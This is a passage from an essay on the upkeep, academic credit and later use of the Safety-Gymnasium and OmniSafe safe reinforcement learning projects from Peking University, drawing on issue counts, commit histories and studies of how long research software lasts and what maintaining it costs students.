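Students probably did most of this work, but public pages identify only one of the main contributors as a student, Xuehai Pan, whose GitHub profile describes a PhD student at Peking University. It is unclear whether Zhang, Zhou, Ji, Huang and Sun were undergraduates, visiting students, doctoral students or employees when they wrote the code.

The group's own descriptions don't show which of those positions each of the six held. OmniSafe's README lists all six and Juntao Dai as members of a research team "directed by Prof. Yaodong Yang", which could describe people in any of those positions. Email addresses don't help much either, because only one of the nine names in the Safety-Gymnasium snapshot came with an academic address, apparently Pan's.

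Later careers are just as poorly documented. Pan's profile describes work on large language models and AI alignment and lists Safe RLHF, the group's language-model project, first, which fits the group's change of direction. No later positions are established for the others, so the records can't show whether maintaining the software helped anyone get a doctoral place or a job.

The missing information about who did the work limits any estimate of what they gave up to do it. A month spent answering questions is a different sacrifice for an undergraduate who wants research experience, a doctoral student with a thesis to finish, and an engineer on a salary.

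### Mostly questions

OmniSafe's issues are the best record of the daily work. The list from about May 2024 has 34 issues from roughly the previous year. Members of the group opened seven, mostly as notes to themselves about things to fix or add. Users opened the other 27, of which 22 were labeled as questions, three as feature requests and two as bugs.

Some users wanted help with installation. One reported that all three ways of running the code had failed on Windows, which the group doesn't officially support, and another asked how to use the Dockerfile, a file of instructions for setting up the software in an isolated system. Other users asked for something closer to tutoring, such as an explanation of why the code added the same cost network repeatedly, how two similar planning methods differed, or how to test a model after training it. Two users wrote in Chinese, and one of their questions,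 about the Lagrangian version of the SAC algorithm, received 19 comments.

The most common difficulty was getting OmniSafe to work with a custom environment, which four users asked about. One of their questions, from about October 2023, drew 59 comments before someone closed it. About a month after it was posted, Zhou opened an issue proposing a tutorial on the subject, and in about March 2024 submitted a new interface for custom environments. The README now links to two step-by-step tutorials. Zhou probably wanted to avoid repeating the same explanation, although the records don't connect the 59 comments to the tutorial.

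Bugs were more common when the software was new. Of the 43 issues Ecosyste.ms had recorded by spring 2023, 20 were labelled "bug" and 14 "question". One user filed six reports, including one that the code standardised the same quantity twice, and sent a fix for another problem. Older issues on the list include a failure on Apple's M1 computers and a tutorial that didn't work.

Dependencies caused steady trouble, even after the group moved from mujoco-py to the official MuJoCo bindings. The group pinned the version of PyTorch that OmniSafe required, later did the same for the data-handling package pandas, and removed a similar restriction on a third package. In one of the earliest reports on Ecosyste.ms' list, OmniSafe stopped with an error because a MuJoCo object lacked an attribute the code used.

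Safety-Gymnasium had only 23 issues by mid-2024, including 12 questions and seven bug reports. Researchers who use it through OmniSafe probably report problems to OmniSafe first, so the low count may reflect where people ask for help as much as how well the environments work.

### Reply times and closing times

The OmniSafe developers promise to reply within two to three working days, but no public data directly show whether they do. Ecosyste.ms measures how long issues take to close, and a developer can reply the same day and close the issue a month later. In spring 2023, OmniSafe's issues took an average of 27 days to close and its pull requests took six. As of mid-2024, Safety-Gymnasium's issues took about a month and its pull requests took 11 days.

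A 2026 copy of SourcePulse's *omnisafe by PKU-Alignment* lists OmniSafe's responsiveness as one day. That would easily meet the promise, but SourcePulse doesn't explain how it calculates the number, and OmniSafe had received only one new issue in the previous 30 days.

Average closing times also become misleading as a project slows down, because they include only closed issues and leave out those that nobody ever answers. Open issues are a better guide to recent maintenance.

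### Work that leaves no trace

Four of the paper's ten authors, including Yang, have no commits in the Safety-Gymnasium snapshot. They may have designed tasks, run experiments, written text or supplied code that a colleague uploaded. For example, the multi-agent tasks reached the main version through a single merge. Supervision is even harder to see in the record, since a professor who spends an hour a week discussing the design with students won't appear there unless one of them mentions it.

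The repositories also don't record hours worked, so readers can't tell whether Zhang's 38 commits took three weeks or most of a year, or how long it took to write the answers in a 59-comment discussion. The experiments behind the benchmark probably took many hours to prepare and check, but their results can appear in the repository as a single upload. Some users will also have asked for help by email or in private chats, which the repositories don't include.

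### Has the inheritor slowed down?

Work on Safety-Gymnasium has slowed considerably. The repository had 65 commits at the early snapshot and gained only five more by February 2025, the last in about May 2024. Ecosyste.ms records a later push on 27 February 2025, and the PKU-Alignment page lists the latest update as 4 December 2025. That update is the most recent known activity, but it may not have changed the main code, since a push can go to a side branch.

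Safety-Gymnasium's backlog grew over the same period, from four open issues and one open pull request in February 2025 to 12 issues and two pull requests by early 2026. Counts from Ecosyste.ms, which probably combine issues and pull requests, were seven in May 2025 and ten later that year.

The later Ecosyste.ms record also covers nine issues from the preceding year and gives no average closing time for them, which implies that nobody had closed any. They averaged 0.78 comments each, compared with 2.83 for issues from the year to mid-2024. The group still merged two of the year's five pull requests, and those that closed took about 14 hours on average.

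OmniSafe followed a similar course about half a year later. Around April 2024, Zhou opened an issue titled "Long-term Support", inviting other researchers to have their algorithms added to the library. Commits stopped around October. In February 2025, OmniSafe had ten open issues, 99 closed issues and four open pull requests. Its last known push was on 17 March 2025. No 2026 count of open issues is available.

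A lack of commits doesn't by itself mean neglect. Changing a benchmark makes new results harder to compare with old ones, so a group that had finished its environments and fixed the known bugs would have good reason to stop making changes.

Safety-Gymnasium doesn't quite fit that description, because the group described parts of it as unfinished. In the README, the developers called the lack of Python 3.11 support temporary and said they planned to move the large files to a cloud service so that the newest version could go on the registry. Both notes were still there two years after the last release.

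Its dependencies have also aged. Ecosyste.ms lists its required version of Gymnasium as 0.26.3, although the release notes record an update to 0.28.1. The current version in April 2026 was 1.3.0, according to the Farama Foundation's *gymnasium 1.3.0* (2026), and it requires Python 3.10 or later. The OmniSafe developers test their library on Python 3.8, 3.9 and 3.10. Under Python's published schedule, security fixes for 3.10 ended in October 2026.

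Users can still run Safety-Gymnasium as before by setting up an old version of Python in a separate environment. But it is getting harder to combine with newer tools, and eventually somebody will have to update it or work around it, as the group did with Safety Gym.

People still install Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, both by Ji and colleagues. In a copy of the download statistics from 2026, Safety-Gymnasium had 2,746 downloads in 30 days and 93,769 in total, and OmniSafe had 1,239 and 28,670. Real use is lower than these figures. Safety-Gymnasium's first beta version alone had 552 downloads in three months, but hardly anyone has a reason to install it, so those downloads more likely came from automated systems that copy every version of a package.

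The group has turned to other projects. In early 2026, its list of recently updated projects was headed by VLA-Arena and SafeVLA, which concern models that control robots from images and written instructions. But it also leaves issues open in its newer software. Align Anything, a much more popular project for training models on feedback, had 29 open issues, and Safe RLHF had 16. Some of Safety-Gymnasium's backlog may therefore reflect how the group normally works, as well as its loss of interest in older tools.

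A stale repository can still be better maintained than the alternatives. In June 2026, OpenTrain compared two repositories containing code for the paper *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It labelled OmniSafe "best maintained" but also "stale", because its last push was 460 days old. The other repository's last push was 746 days old.

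## What surveys and studies of academic software say about students

Within a year and a half of opening, the Safety-Gymnasium repository had almost stopped changing, and one person had made most of its commits. Neither is unusual for academic software. Most code released with research papers gets far less attention than the Peking University group gave its two projects, although bigger scientific packages often stay active for years longer. The evidence on how this work affects students is weaker, because researchers have mostly asked the students' supervisors or counted commits.

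### When the student leaves

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for research software through a programme called Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation (CSSI). In October 2019, about 80 researchers and software specialists met in Texas to discuss the programme's future, and the organisers sent them a questionnaire beforehand. *Future Directions of the Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation (CSSI) Program* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2020) printed the answers without names.

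About 40 people answered a question about how project leaders deal with "the loss in progress" when senior staff leave or students graduate. Most described a precaution, such as having the old and new students overlap or putting two people on every part of the code, but several admitted that this often fails. One wrote that the software sometimes languishes or becomes obsolete for years, and called the problem common. Another said development "takes a hit and a back seat" until a new student arrives. A third spends weekends coding to fill the gap.

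The question assumed there would be a loss, so it probably drew more complaints than a neutral one would have. But some respondents said they had no such trouble, including one with an established team and one at a national laboratory. That suggests the problem comes more from relying on people who are bound to leave than from the code students write.

A project can survive student turnover. One respondent described MVAPICH2, a library that lets the processors in a supercomputer exchange data. Graduate students had done about 70% of its design work and full-time staff the rest, and the NSF had supported it for 18 years. Few academic projects have staff and funding for that long.

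Five years later, the same programme's investigators were still worried that much scientific software depends on student teams that may not last beyond graduation (*2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting August 12 to 13, 2024, Charlotte, NC*, 2025).

Self-driving car researchers have made a similar complaint about datasets. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 647 papers since 2012 that each introduced a new real-world driving dataset. They argue that the people who release a dataset are left to maintain it almost alone, which is unrealistic "as students graduate, researchers move on, and grants end". Download links break and evaluation code stops working with current dependencies, much as Safety Gym did.

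Yoo and colleagues argue that datasets can break after their creators graduate, but they measured citations rather than decay. Citations go overwhelmingly to a few datasets. A dataset that nobody cites may have broken after its creator graduated, or it may have been too small or too hard to find from the start, both of which they also list as causes.

### How long research code stays active

Estimates of how long research code lasts range from two weeks to more than six years, mostly because researchers have counted different kinds of code. *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software* (Hasselbring et al., 2019) reports the median lifespan of GitHub repositories connected to publications as five years in computer science and 15 days in computational science, where people write programs to study something else, such as the climate or molecules. Company employees maintain some of the long-lived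 computer science projects, so the five-year median isn't a good guide to how long students' projects last.

*An Environment for Sustainable Research Software in Germany and Beyond* (2020), by the German research-software developers Anzt, Bach and colleagues, cites data with the same 15-day median and adds that a third of the repositories had been active for less than a day. It concludes that many authors upload code only to get a paper published. Those authors never planned to maintain their code, so they haven't neglected it.

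The largest study, *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025), leaves such uploads out. It used language models to pick out 18,247 scientific projects from a huge archive of public code, and counted a project as abandoned if it had gone six months without a commit. On average, projects survived 6.44 years within a 15-year window. Computer science had the shortest average of any field, at 5.74 years, and code written for a particular publication lasted 3.94 years.

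Malviya Thakur and colleagues also tested whether academic involvement affects abandonment. At any given time, a project with a university address among its main contributors was about 8% more likely to be abandoned than an otherwise similar project without one. They suggest that short academic commitments may be the reason. The effect is small for something that supervisors describe as a constant threat. However, the sample included only projects with more than 300 commits, at least three contributors and more than six months of continuous activity, so it would have excluded many that collapsed when their only student left.

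Scientific projects had about an 8% lower risk of abandonment than non-scientific ones of similar size and age. Academic software, at least once it is established, doesn't seem to be worse maintained than other software.

Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe had 70 and 189 commits by early 2025, too few to qualify for this sample. They received regular commits for roughly 16 months and two years, respectively, well short of the averages, but those come from larger projects.

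Software for checking whether AI systems treat groups of people fairly may be a closer comparison. According to *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025), many of the active projects had existed for only one to three years, while the inactive ones had often gone two to four years without a commit. If many of the active projects are simply new, it is normal for this kind of project to be developed intensively for a short time and then stop receiving updates.

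### Code published with AI papers

The main counts of code from AI papers are now out of date. *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers* (Boyang Zhang, 2019) examined 1,798 repositories. Only 20% had received a commit in the previous 90 days, and only 5% contained either of two standard files that set up the software a program needs.

In *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 36,679 papers from ten conferences between 2010 and 2019. About a fifth came with code, and 8.1% of the links no longer worked. The share of papers with code rose from about 5% to about 35% over the decade, so authors were releasing more code each year that might need maintenance.

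Boyang Zhang named authors' replies to users as one reason for the top repositories' popularity, but neither study measured how often authors reply. Alrashedy and Binjahlan (2023), in *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?*, did, using 309 repositories that software-engineering researchers had released with their papers. Software engineers should be better at this than most academics. Yet about two-thirds of the repositories had no interaction with the public at all. Even in the 47 where the owner had answered at least one issue, owners answered only 41% of issues, after an average of about 23 days. (Some authors reply from a different account, which is why the two researchers restricted the count to those 47.)

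The Peking University group looks good beside these figures:

| Measure | Source of comparison | Result there | OmniSafe | Safety-Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | Boyang Zhang | 44% of repositories had fewer than 10 | 189 | 70 |
| Average time to close an issue | Alrashedy and Binjahlan | 87 days | 27 days | about a month |
| Average time to close a pull request | Alrashedy and Binjahlan | 16 days | 6 days | 11 days |

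The comparison makes the group look somewhat better than it should, because its closing times come from the projects' busy early period. Still, the group did more than most academics do after publishing code. It also had more work to do, because a benchmark is only useful if strangers can run it, while most code published with a paper has hardly any users.

Alrashedy and Binjahlan read the first issue in each repository and found that 36% were about installation, 28% were about bugs and about a quarter were requests for more information. OmniSafe's users likewise mostly asked for help.

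### What the work does to an academic career

Maintenance takes time that a student could spend on papers, and academic employers mostly count papers. Anzt and colleagues wrote that developers of lasting research software publish less as a result. They added that most of these developers are doctoral students or postdocs on temporary contracts with no training in the work. At the 2024 NSF meeting, the investigators reported that people often see building tools as a "career killer".

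These are the opinions of people who want more money and recognition for research software. Brown, Slaughter and Weber's *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (2025) gives them some statistical support. It compares how often authors write code for their papers with their h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each. Authors who had written code for any of their papers had lower h-indexes than those who never had. The gap was wider for those who coded for most of their papers and widest for those who always did.

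Age probably explains part of this, because the h-index can only rise over time and students write more code than professors do. Brown, Slaughter and Weber also found that the result depends on where an author's name usually appears on papers. Among people who are usually first author, occasional coders scored higher than those who never coded, those who coded for most of their papers scored about the same, and only those who always coded scored lower. Among people usually in the middle of the list, all three groups of coders scored lower than those who never coded.

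The penalty seems to depend on whether the programmer also leads papers. A doctoral student who builds a benchmark and is first author on its paper may face no penalty, but there is more reason to worry about a student who keeps writing code for papers that other people lead. The figures can't show that coding causes the lower scores, however, because groups may assign the programming to people who were already less likely to lead papers.

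### A dispute over credit in lattice physics

In *On credit attribution and research software*, Sciarra (2026) describes his dispute with former colleagues at Goethe University Frankfurt. Sciarra, a former doctoral student, had worked for years on the group's software for lattice quantum chromodynamics, which simulates quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, on a grid of points in space and time. These simulations need supercomputers and a great deal of specialised code. He made 91% of the commits to BaHaMAS, one of the group's programs, between 2014 and 2025.

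By his account, he suggested a follow-up to a paper he and two colleagues published in 2021. Some of the group then began one without telling him, using software he had helped write. After he objected, the two sides reached a provisional agreement, and a draft conference paper listed him as an author. The agreement collapsed when he complained about a second project, and the others took the matter to Germany's national ombuds committee for research integrity.

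The committee concluded in 2025 that the others could publish without Sciarra as an author if they recognised his contributions in the acknowledgements and cited the earlier paper. It found that his proposal would have needed more detail to justify authorship. It also could not confirm any scientific misconduct by the senior physicist involved. Sciarra sent a rebuttal, but the committee declined to change its assessment. It later reviewed the acknowledgements and accepted a revised version as sufficient in April 2026.

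Sciarra considers the reasoning inadequate and says the committee didn't address much of his evidence. He also reports that his research collaboration excluded him from its next funding period after promising him a position in its application. All of this, including the committee's findings, comes from his side of the dispute. He acknowledges that his involvement may have affected what he chose to include, that he never saw what the other side submitted, and that commit counts don't settle who deserves authorship.

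Sciarra's general argument doesn't depend on who was right. German research guidelines allow software contributions to justify authorship, but he doubts that groups apply this consistently. He points out that someone who spent months on software essential to a study may get only a line of thanks, while someone who drafts part of the paper in half an hour may qualify as an author. He also cites Brown, Slaughter and Weber, who found that almost a third of the articles they studied had code contributors who were not authors.

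Giving developers authorship for every use of their program would put the developers of popular tools on hundreds of papers they had nothing else to do with. Sciarra accepts that developers shouldn't claim undeserved credit, but he offers no rule for deciding when they deserve authorship.

There is no sign of a dispute like this at Peking University, where all six people who committed code to Safety-Gymnasium in its first year belonged to the team that published it. But authorship of the first paper rewards building the software, not answering questions two years later, when other people are publishing papers that depend on the answers.

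### What students gain

The NSF questionnaire also asked whether doctoral students should do non-research tasks such as software maintenance. Respondents were divided. One called the practice exploitative and asked how assigning students difficult work outside their field furthers their education. Another warned that too much of this work could put a student's degree at risk.

Others thought that students benefit from maintenance. The respondent who made this case most fully said that it teaches skills that are useful outside universities, makes students more visible and widens their network, but still wanted students to do it only part of the time. Several others said that it helps new students learn the code before they begin their own research, and that those who go into industry will need the experience.

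The investigators at the 2024 meeting wrote that public code on GitHub makes the lack of recognition less of a problem for students going into industry, but that academic recognition remains difficult to get. A software company can read an applicant's code, while a university hiring committee is more likely to read a list of publications. A year of work on OmniSafe could therefore help a student who wants a job in industry but hold back one who wants an academic career.

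Maintaining research software may bring some academic rewards. Alrashedy and Binjahlan found that papers with more popular repositories tended to have more citations, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.17, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It may also arise because good papers attract users to their code, not because maintenance brings citations.

All the claims about jobs come from supervisors and other senior people. None of these studies followed students who had maintained software to see where they ended up, or compared them with classmates who had not.

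### The people nobody asked

The people who answered the NSF questionnaire had chosen to attend a workshop on research software, and about half of the attendees didn't answer. Most answered from the perspective of people who run projects and employ students. Such a group wouldn't include students who gave up a doctorate because of the workload, or students who enjoyed the work and left for a well-paid job.

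Repository studies avoid that problem because they don't rely on volunteers, but they record commits instead of hours. None of the studies here measured how many hours a week students spend on maintenance, how often it delays a degree or how many students burn out, so the overall burden is unknown.

It probably also varies a lot by field. In Malviya Thakur and colleagues' sample, mathematics projects lasted about two years longer on average than computer science projects. Lattice physicists may use the same programs for a decade, while a safe-RL benchmark can go out of fashion much sooner. Its developers would then have fewer years of upkeep, but also less time to benefit from it.

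The lack of evidence about students in China is a larger gap. Boyang Zhang and Lin's group both worked at Chinese universities, but they studied code from international AI papers and didn't interview students. The evidence about careers comes mainly from the United States and Germany, where funding, contracts and the rules for finishing a doctorate may differ from those at Peking University. There is also no known survey of safe-RL developers. A short questionnaire sent to the six people behind Safety-Gymnasium's early code would reveal more about what they gave up to write it than any of these larger studies.

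## What credit the rebuilding brought

The public academic credit for building Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe consists mainly of two papers and the citations to them. Ji and colleagues presented Safety-Gymnasium as a poster in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, on 14 December 2023. OmniSafe appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) in September 2024. Nobody has recorded what the developers gave up to do this work.

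### Two venues that accept software

NeurIPS started its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 for work whose main product is a dataset or a benchmark, because reviewers in the main track tended to want a new method. Authors must document, license and release their work, supply what others need to reproduce the results, and submit a plan for hosting and maintenance. Reviewers decide on the paper before most of the maintenance is due, so they can judge only the plan.

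Ji and colleagues published OmniSafe in JMLR's section for open-source machine-learning software, which has existed since 2007. Authors submit a description of about four pages, and reviewers also assess the software, including its documentation, its licence, signs of an active user community, and whether a comparison with earlier packages shows significant progress. Ji and colleagues wrote their paper to fit these requirements. It has four pages of text before the acknowledgements and references, and much of that text is about unit tests, automated code checks, tutorials and the neglect of OpenAI's older algorithms. Joaquin Vanschoren, who edited the paper for JMLR, had helped to found the NeurIPS track, so some of the same people created and ran both routes to academic credit.

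A publication in NeurIPS or JMLR helps in a job application. Many Chinese departments use the China Computer Federation's rankings when they hire staff or decide who can graduate, and the federation puts both in its top class. A department may still give a benchmark or software paper less credit than a paper on a new method, though practice probably varies.

A reader of a reference list could not make that distinction. *CRAX* (2026), which introduces a newer safe-RL benchmark, lists Safety-Gymnasium under NeurIPS without naming the track. OmniSafe usually looks like an ordinary journal article, apart from its length. On GitHub, PKU-Alignment begins its one-line descriptions of the two projects with "NeurIPS 2023:" and "JMLR:".

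As far as is known, the Safety Gym paper by Ray and colleagues at OpenAI never appeared at a peer-reviewed venue. The copy on OpenAI's server is still marked "Preprint. Under review." It became a standard reference anyway. A university group building a replacement had much more to gain from peer review than researchers at a well-known company, who could get attention for a benchmark without it.

### Why citations are hard to count

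It is not established whether Safety-Gymnasium is overtaking Safety Gym in citations. Finding out would take yearly counts for all three papers from the same index, and no such comparison is known. Totals alone would be misleading because Safety Gym had a head start of almost four years and could keep the higher total long after most new papers had switched to citing its replacement. Some users also cite both Peking University papers, so adding those two counts would count them twice.

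Citations of the Safety Gym paper are particularly hard to count. Many researchers cite a preprint with the identifying number assigned by the preprint server arXiv, as Ji and colleagues did for Safety Gym in the OmniSafe paper. But the number they gave belongs to *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019), which compares methods for learning Atari games from recorded data. The two papers have similar titles, and both came out in late 2019. The reference also includes a volume and a page, which preprints don't have, so the group probably copied it from an automatically generated entry. An index that matches references by number could credit the citation to the Atari paper.

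Confusion over names can also misplace credit. The Rankless profile *Jiaming Ji*, based on the free publication database OpenAlex, lists 15 papers. Besides reinforcement learning, they cover zinc alloys, polymers and life support during lung transplants, so the profile almost certainly combines several people with the same name. One entry is blank, and the other 14 include a 2010 study of metal alloys but neither of Ji's software papers, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe. Juntao Dai appears under that name in the Safety-Gymnasium paper but as Josef Dai in the conference's record of it, so an index could easily treat him as two people.

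GitHub stars, which users click to bookmark or endorse a project, are easier to count but mean less. OmniSafe had 899 in February 2025, more than 91% of the repositories on RepositoryStats, according to that site. By mid-2026, PKU-Alignment had about 1,100 stars for OmniSafe and 571 for Safety-Gymnasium. OmniSafe had gained about 33 stars a month up to February 2025 and about 12 a month after that, so it was still attracting interest well after regular development had ended.

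### How OpenAI got credit for the replacement

Some of the credit never reaches the right paper. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, introduced an algorithm that focuses especially on rare episodes with very high costs. The group published the paper at ICML, another leading conference, and posted it as a preprint in January 2026.

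They clearly used the Peking University group's environments. Their tasks have names like SafetyPointGoal1-v0, the form used in OmniSafe's example code. They also ran Circle and velocity tasks, which OpenAI never included in Safety Gym.

Gao and colleagues call the software "Safety Gymnasium" in the main text and cite "Ji et al., 2024", the OmniSafe paper, which describes a library of algorithms and not the environments. They call it Safety Gym in the captions of their results, and in an appendix they describe Safety Gym as "the standard API for safe reinforcement learning developed by Open AI". Their references include neither the Safety-Gymnasium paper nor Ray and colleagues' paper.

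The Safety-Gymnasium paper introduced the environments but got no citation. The OmniSafe paper, from the same Peking University group, got one, and the text credited OpenAI with software it didn't write. The group lost little, because the two papers share nine of their ten authors. But Yifan Zhong, who co-wrote only the Safety-Gymnasium paper, missed out on a citation, while Mickel Liu, who co-wrote only the OmniSafe paper, gained one for environments described in the other paper.

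*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the robots in almost identical words. It uses the name Safety Gym but credits it to "Ji et al., 2023" and doesn't mention OpenAI in the description. The label is ambiguous, because Ji was first author of both the Safety-Gymnasium paper and the OmniSafe preprint in 2023.

The group's own writing has added to the confusion. In the OmniSafe paper, Ji and colleagues wrote that they tested their algorithms in "Safety-Gym (Ray et al., 2019)", but its example code loads a Safety-Gymnasium task. They may have meant that the tasks originally came from OpenAI, or they may have run some tests in the old software to compare their results with older papers. Either way, a reader could reasonably conclude that OmniSafe runs on OpenAI's code.

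The group kept the familiar names and tasks, which made the replacement easy to mistake for the original. The choice of name probably contributed more to this confusion than carelessness did.

### A small sample of recent papers

Eight papers from 2025 and 2026, including the three already discussed, give a rough idea of how researchers refer to the software. One, *CRAX*, presents a benchmark of its own, and the other seven report experiments on tasks of this kind.

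Two of the seven papers use the current name. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) lists four Safety-Gymnasium tasks by their full identifiers. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also refers readers to the group's documentation website, but most indexes don't count this as a citation. Gao and colleagues use both the old and new names.

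The other four papers use the old name or a close variant. *Controlling Underestimation Bias* and *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use "Safety Gym", *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses "SafetyGym", and *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses "Safe-Gym".

Using the old name does not prove that a paper credited the wrong group. The last three papers use it for tasks that already existed in OpenAI's version, such as steering a robot to a goal or pressing a button, and they may have used the original code or cited the Peking University group under the old name. At least three of the eight papers cite the group: *CRAX*, Gao and colleagues, and *Controlling Underestimation Bias*.

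These counts are only indicative, because the eight papers are a very small sample, weren't chosen at random, and include two that share too much wording to count as independent. Still, the counts suggest that OpenAI's name for the benchmark remains in common use more than six years after the release, even among people who run the replacement.

### A new suite can be published, a repair usually cannot

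Academic credit may explain much of what the group did. A paper about a new benchmark can collect citations for years, while a repair to someone else's benchmark is usually just noted in its change history. Researchers who need both working environments and papers therefore have good reason to build a new suite, whatever their other motives.

Other groups also chose to write a new package and a paper to go with it. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for safe-RL methods in autonomous driving, appeared 12 days after the Peking University group created the SafePO repository. It criticized the "previous code-base" for having only older algorithms, being hard to separate into parts and relying on a deprecated version of TensorFlow. Ji and colleagues later made very similar complaints about OpenAI's code. *GUARD* (2024) offered a "Generalized Unified" safe-RL benchmark with several advantages over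 existing ones, although Safety-Gymnasium had already been presented as "A Unified Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark". *CRAX* followed in 2026.

However, a simpler reason nobody repaired the original is that OpenAI had left at least one user's repair waiting for years. Anyone who wanted to share a working version had to publish it under their own name, even if they didn't care about papers, but they didn't need to enlarge it.

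If the incentive account is right, groups will rebuild benchmarks with added features instead of just repairing them, work hardest before paper deadlines, and do much less once a paper is accepted. These predictions can be checked against the records.

The prediction about added features holds, since Safety-Gymnasium is much larger than Safety Gym. But people who sincerely thought the field lacked environments would have added features too. The improvements that Ji and colleagues chose to list are more informative. Two of the four major ones, replacing mujoco-py and making installation easy, are repairs. The other two are new robots and tasks, and better visuals. The group evidently thought repairs were worth claiming in a paper, so repairs can earn some academic credit, but whoever makes them also has to build something new.

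The other two predictions depend on dates:

| | Safety-Gymnasium | OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Repository created | 27 January 2023 | 19 November 2022 |
| Paper submitted | by early June 2023 | May 2023 |
| Last full release | 22 August 2023 | probably 27 May 2023 |
| Paper accepted | September 2023 | September 2024 |
| Regular commits ended | about May 2024 | about October 2024 |

OmniSafe fits the prediction about deadlines fairly well. The group posted the preprint on 16 May 2023, submitted the paper to JMLR the same month, and probably made its last full release on GitHub eleven days after the preprint. Safety-Gymnasium fits less well. The group created the repository about four months before the conference deadline and did most of the work that year, but it kept publishing new versions for eleven weeks after the deadline. The paper was under review then, so reviewers may have asked for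 some of the changes. A proper test would compare the number of commits in each month of 2023, but RepositoryStats has no figures for that year.

The evidence for a decline after acceptance is stronger. The group released no new version of Safety-Gymnasium after the conference accepted the paper, and the repository gained only a handful of commits. The group kept adding code to OmniSafe and answering users during the 16 months its paper was with the journal, but regular commits stopped about a month after publication. In the README, which Ecosyste.ms has copied, the developers list the JMLR paper's volume and page numbers and ask users to cite it. Somebody must have added those details after the paper came out, so at least one of the project's last known changes was about collecting citations.

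In the group's defense, mature code needs fewer changes, and development may have ended around the time of acceptance because both happen when a project is finished. The falling share of bug reports among OmniSafe's issues partly supports this. But maturity better explains why the group stopped adding tasks than why Safety-Gymnasium's backlog has grown.

The group's move to language models is another possible explanation, and in some ways a better one. The move began in 2023, before either paper was accepted, and would have drawn people away from robot simulations even if NeurIPS and JMLR had rejected the papers. But it doesn't explain why work on OmniSafe continued for more than a year after the move began and then stopped so soon after publication.

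Incentives probably explain the timing of the work, particularly on OmniSafe, but two projects by the same people are too few to test this well. The timing is also little evidence of what the developers cared about, because someone who wanted only to help other researchers would still have needed papers to stay in academia and might have kept the same schedule. The group also merged two pull requests to Safety-Gymnasium long after the conference, when it was unlikely to get credit for them.

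Maintaining an inherited project can sometimes lead to a publication. For example, the Farama Foundation published a paper in 2025 about Gymnasium, a library it had taken over from OpenAI.

### Who gets the credit inside the group

Each paper has ten authors, with Ji first and Yang last. Both mark Ji, Zhang and Zhou as equal contributors, and the OmniSafe paper also calls them the "core developers".

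The order of the second and third authors follows the work in the repositories. Zhang did most of the early work on Safety-Gymnasium, and Zhou did most of the later work on OmniSafe. Each is second on the paper for that project and third on the other. Ji is first on both, although Zhang made far more commits to Safety-Gymnasium. Xuehai Pan made as many commits to Safety-Gymnasium as Ji and more than Zhou, but its paper does not mark Pan as an equal contributor. Commits show only part of the work, so this isn't evidence of unfairness.

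Researchers who use the environments cite them as "Ji et al.", and the asterisks that mark Zhang and Zhou as equal contributors appear only on the papers. Zhang and Zhou can each still claim shared first authorship on a CV, but people who know the benchmark only from citations will know only Ji's name.

Such a project can bring a junior researcher prominent credit. Ji and colleagues note that Zhou did the Safety-Gymnasium work while visiting Peking University, and Zhou shares first authorship of a NeurIPS paper and a JMLR article. At least two of the other authors, Ruiyang Sun and Yiran Geng, were students, as their email addresses on the university's student domain in the OmniSafe paper indicate. Both are in the middle of the author lists, where the credit is smaller.

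As corresponding author, Yang shares the credit for everything the group publishes. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a biography from his fellowship there in 2024 and 2025, he has more than 100 publications at leading conferences and journals, has over 5,000 citations on Google Scholar, and is a leader of open-source work on three families of language models. Two more papers make little difference to a record that long, though they could be most of a student's. But Yang's credit as supervisor is more secure, because he will still be the corresponding author if all the students leave, and later projects can build on the group's reputation for releasing software.

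People who helped after the papers were written get the least credit. For example, outsiders sent corrections and code to OmniSafe while JMLR was reviewing its paper. When the paper came out in September 2024, all ten authors gave Peking University as their affiliation, and the acknowledgements thanked only funders. Small corrections wouldn't normally justify authorship, but the paper could easily have included a sentence of thanks. The contributors' names are still in the public change history, which may impress an employer who looks there.

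The problem would be more serious for someone who took over the whole project. Suppose a new student spent six months getting Safety-Gymnasium to work with current versions of Python and Gymnasium. Hundreds of people might benefit, and some would publish papers they could not have written otherwise. If they followed the usual practice, they would cite the 2023 paper, and the credit would go to its ten authors. Sciarra made a similar complaint about lattice physics, though he had at least been an author of the earlier paper. The new student could ask users to cite a particular version of the software, with its own list of contributors, but many citation indexes don't count software as reliably as papers. To be sure of credit, the student would have to add enough new tasks to justify another paper, and probably give the result a new name.

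## How the rebuilt code shapes later research

Later experiments show a benchmark's influence on a field's agenda better than citations do, because a citation shows only that someone knew of the benchmark. Researchers may run the maintainers' tasks, keep their default settings, compare new methods with their versions of old ones, and accept their rule for what counts as safe. Many recent papers do at least one of these things with the Peking University code, although some of what they adopt began at OpenAI.

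### Packages built on Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

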